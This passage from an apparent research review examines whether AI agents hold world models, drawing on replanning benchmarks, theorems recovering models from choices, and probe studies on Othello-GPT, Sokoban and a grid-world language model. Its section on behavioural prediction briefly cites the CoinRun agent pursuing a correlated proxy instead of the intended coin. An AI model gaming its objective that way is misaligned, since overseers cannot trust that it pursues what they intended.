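| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 → 44.3% | 22.8 → 25.3% | 9.5 → 9.3% | 7.3 → 9.0% |
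| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3 → 48.8% | 18.8 → 24.0% | 3.3 → 9.5% | 2.3 → 6.0% |

When a tool failed once with an error, the warning brought Claude's score almost back to normal. Claude could retry a tool and carry on, but without the warning it often didn't. A low score with the standard prompt may therefore reflect an agent's habits as much as its abilities.

When errors were permanent, the best score even with the warning was 46.8%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed 69.8% of tasks when nothing failed. On average, warned models recovered from permanent errors 38% of the time, compared with 81% for errors that went away. Permanent errors are the part of ToolMaze closest to a blocked road, and these results suggest that agents find rerouting much harder than retrying. However, the 38% also includes the C1 tasks, where the agent had to recognise that no route existed.

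Agents recovered least often from wrong outputs. With the warning, average recovery was about 28% when a second call would have fixed the problem and about 18% when it wouldn't have. Retrying is no harder after a wrong output than after an error message, so the difference between 81% recovery after error messages and 28% after wrong outputs comes mainly from agents not noticing that the output was wrong.

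Agents recovered best on C2 tasks, where a single substitute was available. They did worse on C1, and also on C3 and C4. More alternatives mean more to search through, but the tasks also grew longer, from about five tool calls in C1 to eleven in C4, which gave agents more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to replanning.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six openly available models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without failures rose by about 18 percentage points, but recovery rose by only about 5. They infer that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training. The evidence for this is weak because the six models come from several developers and differ in much more than size. The recovery figure also includes wrong outputs, which nearly all the models handled badly. Wang and colleagues' comparison of different sizes of the same model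 supports the same inference, but it concerns older systems.

### Changes in the middle of a job

When a function fails, the work an agent has already done usually remains useful. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) created 227 tasks in which a change can force the agent to undo some of its earlier work.

In one sample task, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After it has dispatched a vehicle, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, which moves the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent learns of the change when it checks the clinic's hours. The intended recovery is to cancel the first vehicle's assignment, mark the insulin for reassignment, and look for a new delivery time. The agent then has to create a new shipment, assign it to another vehicle, plan a direct route, and record the delivery before 10:00. An agent can also reach the goal but drop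 a required safeguard, such as keeping the insulin below 8°C, so a score based only on reaching the goal is incomplete.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 35.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 34.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33.2%. Claude solved 41.8% of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action, and 23.7% of the hard ones, in which one problem can lead to another. Allowing several attempts per task improved results, but the best of the three models tested this way still solved fewer than half of the tasks with eight attempts at each.

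Hui and colleagues also ran four models on versions of the tasks without the changes. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably. This is evidence that a model's performance on undisturbed tasks is a poor guide to how well it will handle disruption. The comparison doesn't isolate replanning as well as ToolMaze does, because the disrupted tasks also take more steps and the agent has to discover what happened.

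When the researchers compared successful and failed runs, they found three common mistakes. Some agents kept following the old plan and repeated nearly identical tool calls. Others noticed a problem but misjudged its cause, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Still others made a sensible correction and stopped without checking that it was enough. In one such run, the agent moved resources to where they were needed but never noticed that they covered only part of the demand.

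Thirty of the tasks, 13% of the test, are impossible after the change, and the agent passes these by recognising this and telling the user. Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful runs from which they had removed the common mistakes, and then with reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose from 10.6% to 27.2%, but more than two fifths of that gain came from the impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10.0% to 64.4%. The model also improved at finding new routes, with its score on hard tasks rising from 2.8% to 14.1%.

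### New names for the same actions

Renaming an agent's actions, as in the disguised Blocksworld problems, doesn't take away anything the agent was using, unlike closing a road or breaking a tool. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, used this kind of change to examine a common training method, in which developers train a weaker model to imitate recordings of a strong model's successful runs on a set of tasks. This usually raises the weaker model's scores, but the recordings use the same action names as the test.

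The researchers renamed the actions in 16 environments, using related words in one version ("click" became "press") and meaningless symbols in the other. The tasks stayed the same, and the prompt still listed the valid actions and described what each one did.

Their cleanest comparison is between the same model before and after training. The table gives three examples, with scores out of 100.

| Model and task | Training on recordings | Original names | Related words | Meaningless symbols |
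|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, household tasks | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, science tasks | Before | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| | After | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, online shopping | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

On the household tasks, training made Qwen slightly better with the old names and clearly worse with the new ones. Gemma lost much of its gain on the science tasks when the names changed, but it still did far better than before training, so it had learned more than the old names. In the online shop, Qwen kept nearly all its improvement.

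Scores usually changed little for models the researchers had not trained, which suggests that new names did not make most of the tasks much harder. The exceptions included GPT-5 mini, whose score in another version of the online shop fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the action names but hardly changed when related words replaced them.

Some trained agents kept using the old command names even after the environment corrected them. While shopping for a shirt, one agent tried to "click" on an option. The environment returned an error message giving "press" as the correct command, but the agent then tried to "click" on a size. In a household task, an agent had to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It reasoned sensibly that the CD was probably on the desk, but used "go to" instead of the new command, "navigate to". After a correction, it used "go to" again for a drawer.

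Failures like these suggest that the agent depends on names, because only the names have changed. The desk is in the same place, and moving to it has the same effect. A simple program that translated between the old and new names would restore the original task without giving the agent any information about rooms or objects. If the agent then succeeded, a missing model of the task can't have caused the earlier failure. This wouldn't prove that the agent has such a model, since one that had only memorised sequences of commands would fail and recover in the same way.

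Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly agents preferred the old names by letting them use either the old or the new ones. For each task, they counted the uses of old and new names, added one to each count, and divided the old-name count by the new-name count. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios across all tasks, so 1 means no overall preference. On household tasks, AgentLM-13B, a model trained on recordings, scored 15.5, while the two models without that training scored 0.96 and 1.23.

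A score near 1 doesn't guarantee that an agent can do the task without the old names. In the online shop, the larger AgentLM-70B scored 0.93, but when only the new names worked, its task score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 if those names were related words and to 0 if they were symbols. This may be partly because an agent that uses neither name also scores 1.

A model's dependence on names can rise and then fall during training. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recordings for eight passes through the data, its score on database tasks with the original names rose early, while its scores with new names fell. With further training, the scores with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. A developer who looked only at the original score could have stopped too early and chosen a version more likely to fail after a harmless update to its tools.

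## Does coping with enough changes prove that an agent has a world model?

Any finite set of tests has a finite list of right answers, so an agent could pass them all by looking up each answer in a big enough table. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this objection in 1956 against the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The philosopher Ned Block rediscovered the idea in 1981 and used it to argue that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works inside.

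A lookup table that covers every possible change can be too big to store. In a town with 100 junctions and 200 streets, any of which might close, a map needs one entry per street. A table that gives the next turn for every junction, destination and set of closures needs 100 × 100 × 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁴. No computer could hold that many, so an agent that copes with every set of closures must be using something more compact.

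A tester tries a few hundred street closures at most, and a phone could store a table of responses to all of them. An agent without such a table doesn't necessarily have a map, either. A walker who heads for the station and turns right at every obstacle has neither, and will pass some detour tests. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from "glorified look-up tables" to agents that model their environment, and most real agents are probably somewhere in between.

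Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved in two theorems that anyone who could question a capable enough agent could work out from its choices alone how its world behaves.

### Adapting to interventions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, such as fixing it at a constant or shifting it by a set amount. An agent's regret is the gap between its average payoff after an intervention and the best average payoff it could have achieved. The agent satisfies a regret bound if this gap never exceeds some limit δ, whatever the intervention.

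Suppose an agent chooses perfectly after every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them. The theorem is that, for almost all decision problems meeting certain assumptions, its choices reveal which of the variables that influence the payoff affect which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent has a small regret δ instead of none, its choices reveal an approximate version, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ.

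For example, a commuter has to choose between a bridge and a ferry before seeing either. The bridge takes 10 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, and the ferry always takes 20. An experimenter wants to find p, the probability of a jam when there are roadworks nearby, by watching only which route the commuter takes.

The experimenter sets up a lottery and tells the commuter the odds. With probability q there will be roadworks, and otherwise the police will keep the bridge clear. On average, the bridge then saves 10 − 30pq minutes compared with the ferry. A perfect commuter switches to the ferry when this saving becomes negative, which happens once q passes 1/(3p). If the commuter switches at q = 0.56, p must be about 0.6.

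The experimenter then repeats the lottery, but bans roadworks instead of starting them. If the commuter now switches at q = 0.83, the probability of a jam without roadworks is about 0.4, so roadworks cause jams. If a commuter switches at the right point in every such lottery, their policy must contain this causal information. A commuter whose choices can be up to a minute worse than the best choice could switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61 in the first lottery, so the experimenter could infer only that p is between 0.55 and 0.67.

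The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. One commuter's choice doesn't cause the jam.
- The best decision depends on how the world is. If the ferry were always faster, the commuter would never switch.
- The problem isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as a variable that changes how spread out the payoffs are but not their average.
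- The experimenter knows what each outcome is worth to the agent.

Richens and Everitt also tell the agent which intervention has taken place. This doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that copes without being told could cope just as well if told.

The first assumption is the most restrictive. It fits medical diagnosis but not walking through a town, where every step changes the walker's position. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls it "pretty major". Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without it because they use it mainly to simplify the proofs, but they have not proved this.

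### Choosing between composite goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents whose actions change their situation. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. An action taken in one state leads to another state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose its actions at random. The theorem varies the agent's goals while keeping the world the same.

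A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability p each time the agent pushes it, and the agent has to do one of two things:

- Step left, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Step right, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

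The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely alternative, and its first step shows which one it picked. If p is 0.7, the probability of at most six openings is 0.35, so when k is 6 a perfect agent steps right. The probability of at most seven is 0.62, so when k is 7 it steps left. An observer who sees the switch at 7 out of 10 estimates p as 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete transition model.

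Real agents aren't perfect, so the theorem allows for failures. If the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true transition probability, P̂ is the estimate and n is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle this well. Here δ is a proportion, whereas in the first theorem it was an amount of payoff. Testing a transition N times takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, because each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first step uses one.

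For a door with P = 0.7, 100 pushes give n = 201. If δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.42 / 160), or about 0.05, so the estimate must lie between about 0.65 and 0.75. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which may manage only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the maximum error for the same 100 pushes is about 0.14. If the agent could maintain that fraction over 800 pushes, the maximum error would fall to about 0.05.

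The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.01, the first agent's maximum error is about 0.011, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating the outcome as impossible. This matters for detour tests, which often depend on rare events.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. To get the door open on its next move, an agent needs to know whether pushing or pulling works more often, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, don't narrow down what any transition probability could be. In a world where every action has the same effects, for example, every choice is equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities.

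### Trying the method on a small agent

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless, but the method still worked when average performance was good.

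These agents already had an explicit model of the world, which they used to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover an agent's model from its choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing.

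Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random, such as a choice between the door opening r times in a row and failing to open s times in a row. Goyal and Yadav prove a related result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Their agents see only part of their world, but the world can be reset, so an observer can question them repeatedly from the same point.

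### From the theorems to a detour test

Neither of the original theorems covers an agent that has to walk around a newly closed road. In the 2024 theorem, the world changes but the agent's decision can't affect it. In the 2025 theorem, the agent's actions affect its situation but the rules of the world stay the same.

The gap matters because, as Richens and colleagues point out, coping with a changed world can take more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a warning light and a barrier at a bridge always change at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether the light controls the barrier or the barrier controls the light. But if someone smashes the light, the agent needs to know which controls which to predict whether the barrier will still move.

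Even where a theorem applies, passing one detour test is not nearly enough to meet its requirements. Recovering the whole model requires the agent to perform well on a family of goals for every combination of state, action and outcome, and the small world in the experiment has 2,000 such combinations. An agent can pass a narrow set of tests without a full world model. For example, stored predictions are enough to pass some kinds of reward revaluation test.

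Both theorems also imply that a model is recoverable from an agent that performs sufficiently well, but neither implies that an agent that performs poorly has no model. Richens and colleagues say that their method could underestimate an agent that has learned its environment well but plans badly. Similarly, the large taxi network trained on random walks made illegal turns despite having a fairly accurate internal record of the streets.

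### Is a recoverable model a model inside the agent?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate environments, cites the 2025 theorem as establishing world models "as necessary for general-purpose agents". Whether the theorem shows this depends on what counts as having a world model.

A lookup table could list the best first step for every composite goal involving the door. An observer could recover p from this table just as from any other agent. The table satisfies the theorem's conditions and, in the theorem's sense, contains a world model, even though it never plans.

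Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They show that no agent, however it works, can perform this well unless its policy somehow reflects the true transition probabilities.

This claim is stronger than some older results support. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences. Richens and colleagues object that an observer can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and that this wouldn't show the agent had learned anything about the world. They object similarly to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

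Cifuentes raises a difficulty for the newer theorem too. The theorem's goals have no deadline, so after its first step the agent can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it. It only has to judge correctly which alternative is likelier. An agent could therefore satisfy these goals without finding an efficient route to the door, which is the ability most detour tests are meant to measure. Cifuentes still holds that the agent must know the underlying probabilities to make the first choice correctly, but adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

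The theorem also bears on an old argument in robotics. In 1991, Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model. But information spread through a policy isn't an explicit representation, so someone who agrees with Brooks could accept the theorem and keep most of his view.

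In practice, a table and a usable model differ most clearly when something changes. If someone oils the door and p rises to 0.9, an agent with a separate record of the door can correct one number and choose well for every goal that involves the door, whereas a table needs new entries for all of those goals. The LoCA test measures this kind of transfer, so it gives evidence about whether an agent has a usable model, which the theorem leaves open. However, an agent can also pass the test by replaying old moves.

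### What tested behaviour leaves open

An agent's behaviour under some conditions may be of very little use for predicting what it will do under others, even if it definitely has a world model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent has a causal model and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent.

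Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on unobserved factors. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit all the existing data equally well. Working through their equations gives the following shares of patients who do well.

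| Treatment | Existing patients, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model gives existing patients treatment B, so no amount of watching it treat them would show which model it has. Once patients take the second drug, an AI with the first model keeps choosing B, while one with the second model switches to A.

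An observer can sometimes rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out treatment A only if two probabilities from the existing data add up to more than 1. The first is the probability that a patient given B has blood pressure at the new level and does well. The second is the probability that a patient given A has blood pressure at that level and does badly. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out A.

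Only 40% of the existing patients had blood pressure at the new level, so the total could not have exceeded 0.8, whatever the outcomes. If 90% had been at that level, the data might have been conclusive. An agent is therefore easier to predict after a change that makes a common condition universal than after one that creates a rare condition. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

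If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision. The agent might imagine the change in many ways, and its past behaviour doesn't show which. Some information about the new environment, such as how many patients now have high blood pressure, can make the agent more predictable.

All of this assumes the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues show that the predictions weaken if the agent pursues something merely correlated with the intended outcome, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran right instead of going for the coin. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour does not rule out any future behaviour.

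Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour in one environment, however long it is observed. One example is whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same outcome as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is consistent both with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair and with it believing they are very unfair.

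## Do probes and perturbation tests agree?

Two agents with different models of the world can behave identically in every situation a tester observes, but their internal activity may still differ. Researchers can look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers that read information, such as a taxi's position, from a network's activity. Probes and perturbation tests agree closely for two game-playing networks, but much less clearly for a language model. They can also disagree without either being wrong, because a probe tests what information a network contains, while a perturbation test shows what an agent can do after a change.

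### How researchers train and check a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that predicts moves in a board game keeps track of the board. They run it on many games and, after each move, save the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. They label each list with the true contents of a square. Then they train the probe to predict the label from the numbers, without changing the network, and test the probe on new examples.

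A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. A nonlinear probe has at least one more layer of calculation. It can find more complicated patterns, but it can also compute more of the answer on its own.

A probe's high score means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One useful comparison is the same network with random weights. A probe can often recover some information from that network because its activity still depends on the input, so only the amount by which the probe scores higher on the trained network counts as evidence of learning.

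Another comparison uses control labels, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In the taxi study, for example, researchers could label each intersection red or blue at random. These colours played no part in the network's training, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the control labels has a selectivity of only five points, so its 90% may mostly reflect memorisation. Nonlinear probes tend to have lower selectivity than linear ones.

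*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes to read an object's colour from six language models, but they did no better than probes trained on control labels. Their top ten guesses included the right colour at least 82% of the time in all six models, though there were only about eight colours to choose from.

The test examples also have to differ meaningfully from the training examples. Two positions from the same game can differ by a single move, so a random split of positions may put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole games for testing avoids this, much as the taxi study held out some intersections.

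### Why readable information may go unused

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the network contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, points out that some of it may be left over from earlier processing and not be used again.

Belinkov describes two experiments showing that probes can read a property from a network's activity even when it matters little for the network's task. In one, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which some linguistic property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activity. In the other, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activity. Removing a property that probes could read well did not always harm the model's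 predictions much.

Causal edits, like those that changed the taxi's recorded position, directly test whether a network uses the edited information. Random edits of the same size are a good control, since any large disturbance to a network might change its behavior.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained networks, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving them a board or any rules. To check that memorisation couldn't explain their results, they trained one network on 20 million random games, leaving out any that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games that it could not have memorised, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

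For the network trained on ordinary random games, a nonlinear probe at the best layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Error rates for linear probes never fell below 20%.

The researchers changed the contents of one square on the board, for example by turning a black disc white. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They then repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers also draw on information about the original board and can undo a change made at only one layer.

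The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N moves, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. On 1,000 altered boards that could arise in play, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 that legal play could not reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The impossible boards provide the stronger evidence. No game in training could have led to them, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow. They test whether the network can apply the rules to a new arrangement that exists only inside it.

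### Why the linear probes first failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels. Those probes classified each square as black, white or empty, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the label for a black disc switches after every move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most 37% for a probe on an untrained network.

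This also made editing much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added one list of numbers from the probe to the network's activity at each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a simpler method when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to use more than one method at once, so a probe can find a map that the agent uses without finding everything that determines its moves.

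Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. But according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), shallow networks contain a record of the board and don't use it to choose moves.

### Comparing the probes with forced moves

Probes and perturbation tests agree for the network trained on random games. Probes recover an accurate representation of the board, editing that representation changes the network's moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that the network kept making legal moves after forced deviations.

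The probe and perturbation results for the network trained on championship games disagree less than they first appear to. At the network's best layer, a nonlinear probe read more than 90% of squares correctly, but forced moves soon led the network to play illegally. The probe's error rate of 9.4% means about six wrong squares on a 64-square board, and one wrong square can be enough to make a move illegal. A score above 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network has a usable representation of the board.

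The two networks also use the board differently. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time to see which squares affected a predicted move. In the random-game network, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that learned to imitate good players. Forced moves may therefore disrupt how the championship network evaluates moves, as well as its record of the board.

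### Reading a plan in Sokoban

An agent can represent where everything is and still not plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in an agent that played Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

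The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no separate world model to search. Each of its three main layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the numbers for a square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For either event, a probe could also predict "never".

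These probes had only 160 weights each, so they could memorise little. The researchers trained them on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 runs through other levels. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the visible contents of the board. The probes trained on the agent's activity did far better, so their accuracy did not come from the board position alone.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route that usually connects boxes to targets. The route also improves when the agent has more time. In one test, an obvious first push would block a corridor that the agent needed to enter later. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no idle steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that works back from the far end of the corridor and so takes longer to reach the entrance of a long one.

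### Changing the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers left that route open in the level but edited the agent's activity so that the squares on it read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as part of the plan.

An edit counted as successful if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

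| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but edits to the agent's own route were clearly better than random ones in every layer. The evidence for boxes is strongest in the third layer and fairly weak in the first.

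The researchers also ran a small detour test while reading the plan. After the agent's first step, they added a wall that blocked its planned route for pushing a box. In all five published examples, the plan changed to another route over the next few steps. In five other levels, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the plan changed in only three. They suggest that the agent may stop searching once it has a complete route.

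We can't estimate how often the agent adapts from ten hand-built examples. But the missed shortcuts show how a probe can add to a perturbation test. An agent that overlooks a shorter route can still solve the puzzle, so we couldn't tell from its success rate alone that its plan was out of date.

Together, the probes, the edits and the redrawn plans are strong evidence that this agent plans. They also show that a training method is a poor guide to what an agent learns, since this agent developed something like a model and a search even though the researchers trained it with a "model-free" method.

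### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of test on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model. The model received a text map of the whole grid, with letters marking its position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open ground to mazes.

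The researchers reflected grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length. Across 300 pairs of grids, no change made a significant difference to the success rate or the share of correct moves. Any differences were small, though this doesn't prove that the model treats all directions alike.

A useless key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only a few of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may have contributed, because it explained keys and doors in detail and stressed that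 the agent needs the key to open a door.

### What the decoded map can explain

Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal map by recording the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use this activity and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open ground. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly overall. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

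The researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but the comparison doesn't really test this. Their linear probe adds a score based on the model's activity to one based on a square's coordinates. A different grid raises or lowers the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square, which makes it nearly impossible for the probe to move its predicted goal from one square to another. The probe would do badly even if the model stored the goal's position in a linear form.

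The nonlinear score also needs a baseline, but the study doesn't compare the map probe with an untrained network or with control labels. Walls surround each grid, so a probe could label the border squares from their coordinates alone. In an 11-by-11 grid, those are 40 of the 121 squares, or about a third. The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence because they differ from grid to grid. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guess for each position was less than two squares off on average. The model's activity does seem to contain a rough map, though one with poor information about walls.

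Arghal and colleagues then worked out the shortest route on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct on that map. They interpret this as evidence that many failures happen because the agent's map is inaccurate, rather than because it isn't pursuing the goal.

That is possible, but 57.9% is not far above what an unrelated map could produce. On open ground, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map could make half of all moves look right. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, the figure fell to 37.4%. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87% right) better than the decoded one (82.5%). The opposite would be more likely if the agent relied on the decoded map. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal,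 but that also gave each move more chances to count as right.

Causal edits did not establish whether the model uses the map read by the probe. The researchers copied activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying it at any one of three layers did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Copying it at all layers together did change the move, but only in two places: at the part of the prompt that contains the grid, which is close to giving the model a different grid, and just before the answer, which is close to giving it a different answer.

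The failed edits don't show that the map is unused. In Othello-GPT, editing one layer was also not enough, because later layers could restore the original board. GPT-OSS-20B can also attend to the grid in its prompt while it reasons, so it may not need the map stored before reasoning. After reasoning, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

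Another limit of probes is that researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Changing the environment revealed that a key would attract the agent, but the map probe could not have revealed this because it had no label for keys.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A third kind of evidence comes from how a network learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network with a world model should use it when learning something new. They gave networks a little extra training on small invented tasks, then checked which situations the networks treated alike.

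In Othello, the researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and trained a network on a few examples. If two games lead to the same board, the network should give both the same answer. It should also treat different boards differently over many random assignments. They scored these two abilities separately, with 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a network whose answers carry no information about the board.

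A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training on Othello but got worse on the second. All of them had learned to choose legal moves about 90% of the time or more.

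The networks tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it drew still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense for a network trained only on next moves, but it would cause trouble in a task that depends on the exact discs. Networks with better scores learned such tasks more successfully, including identifying which player had more discs.

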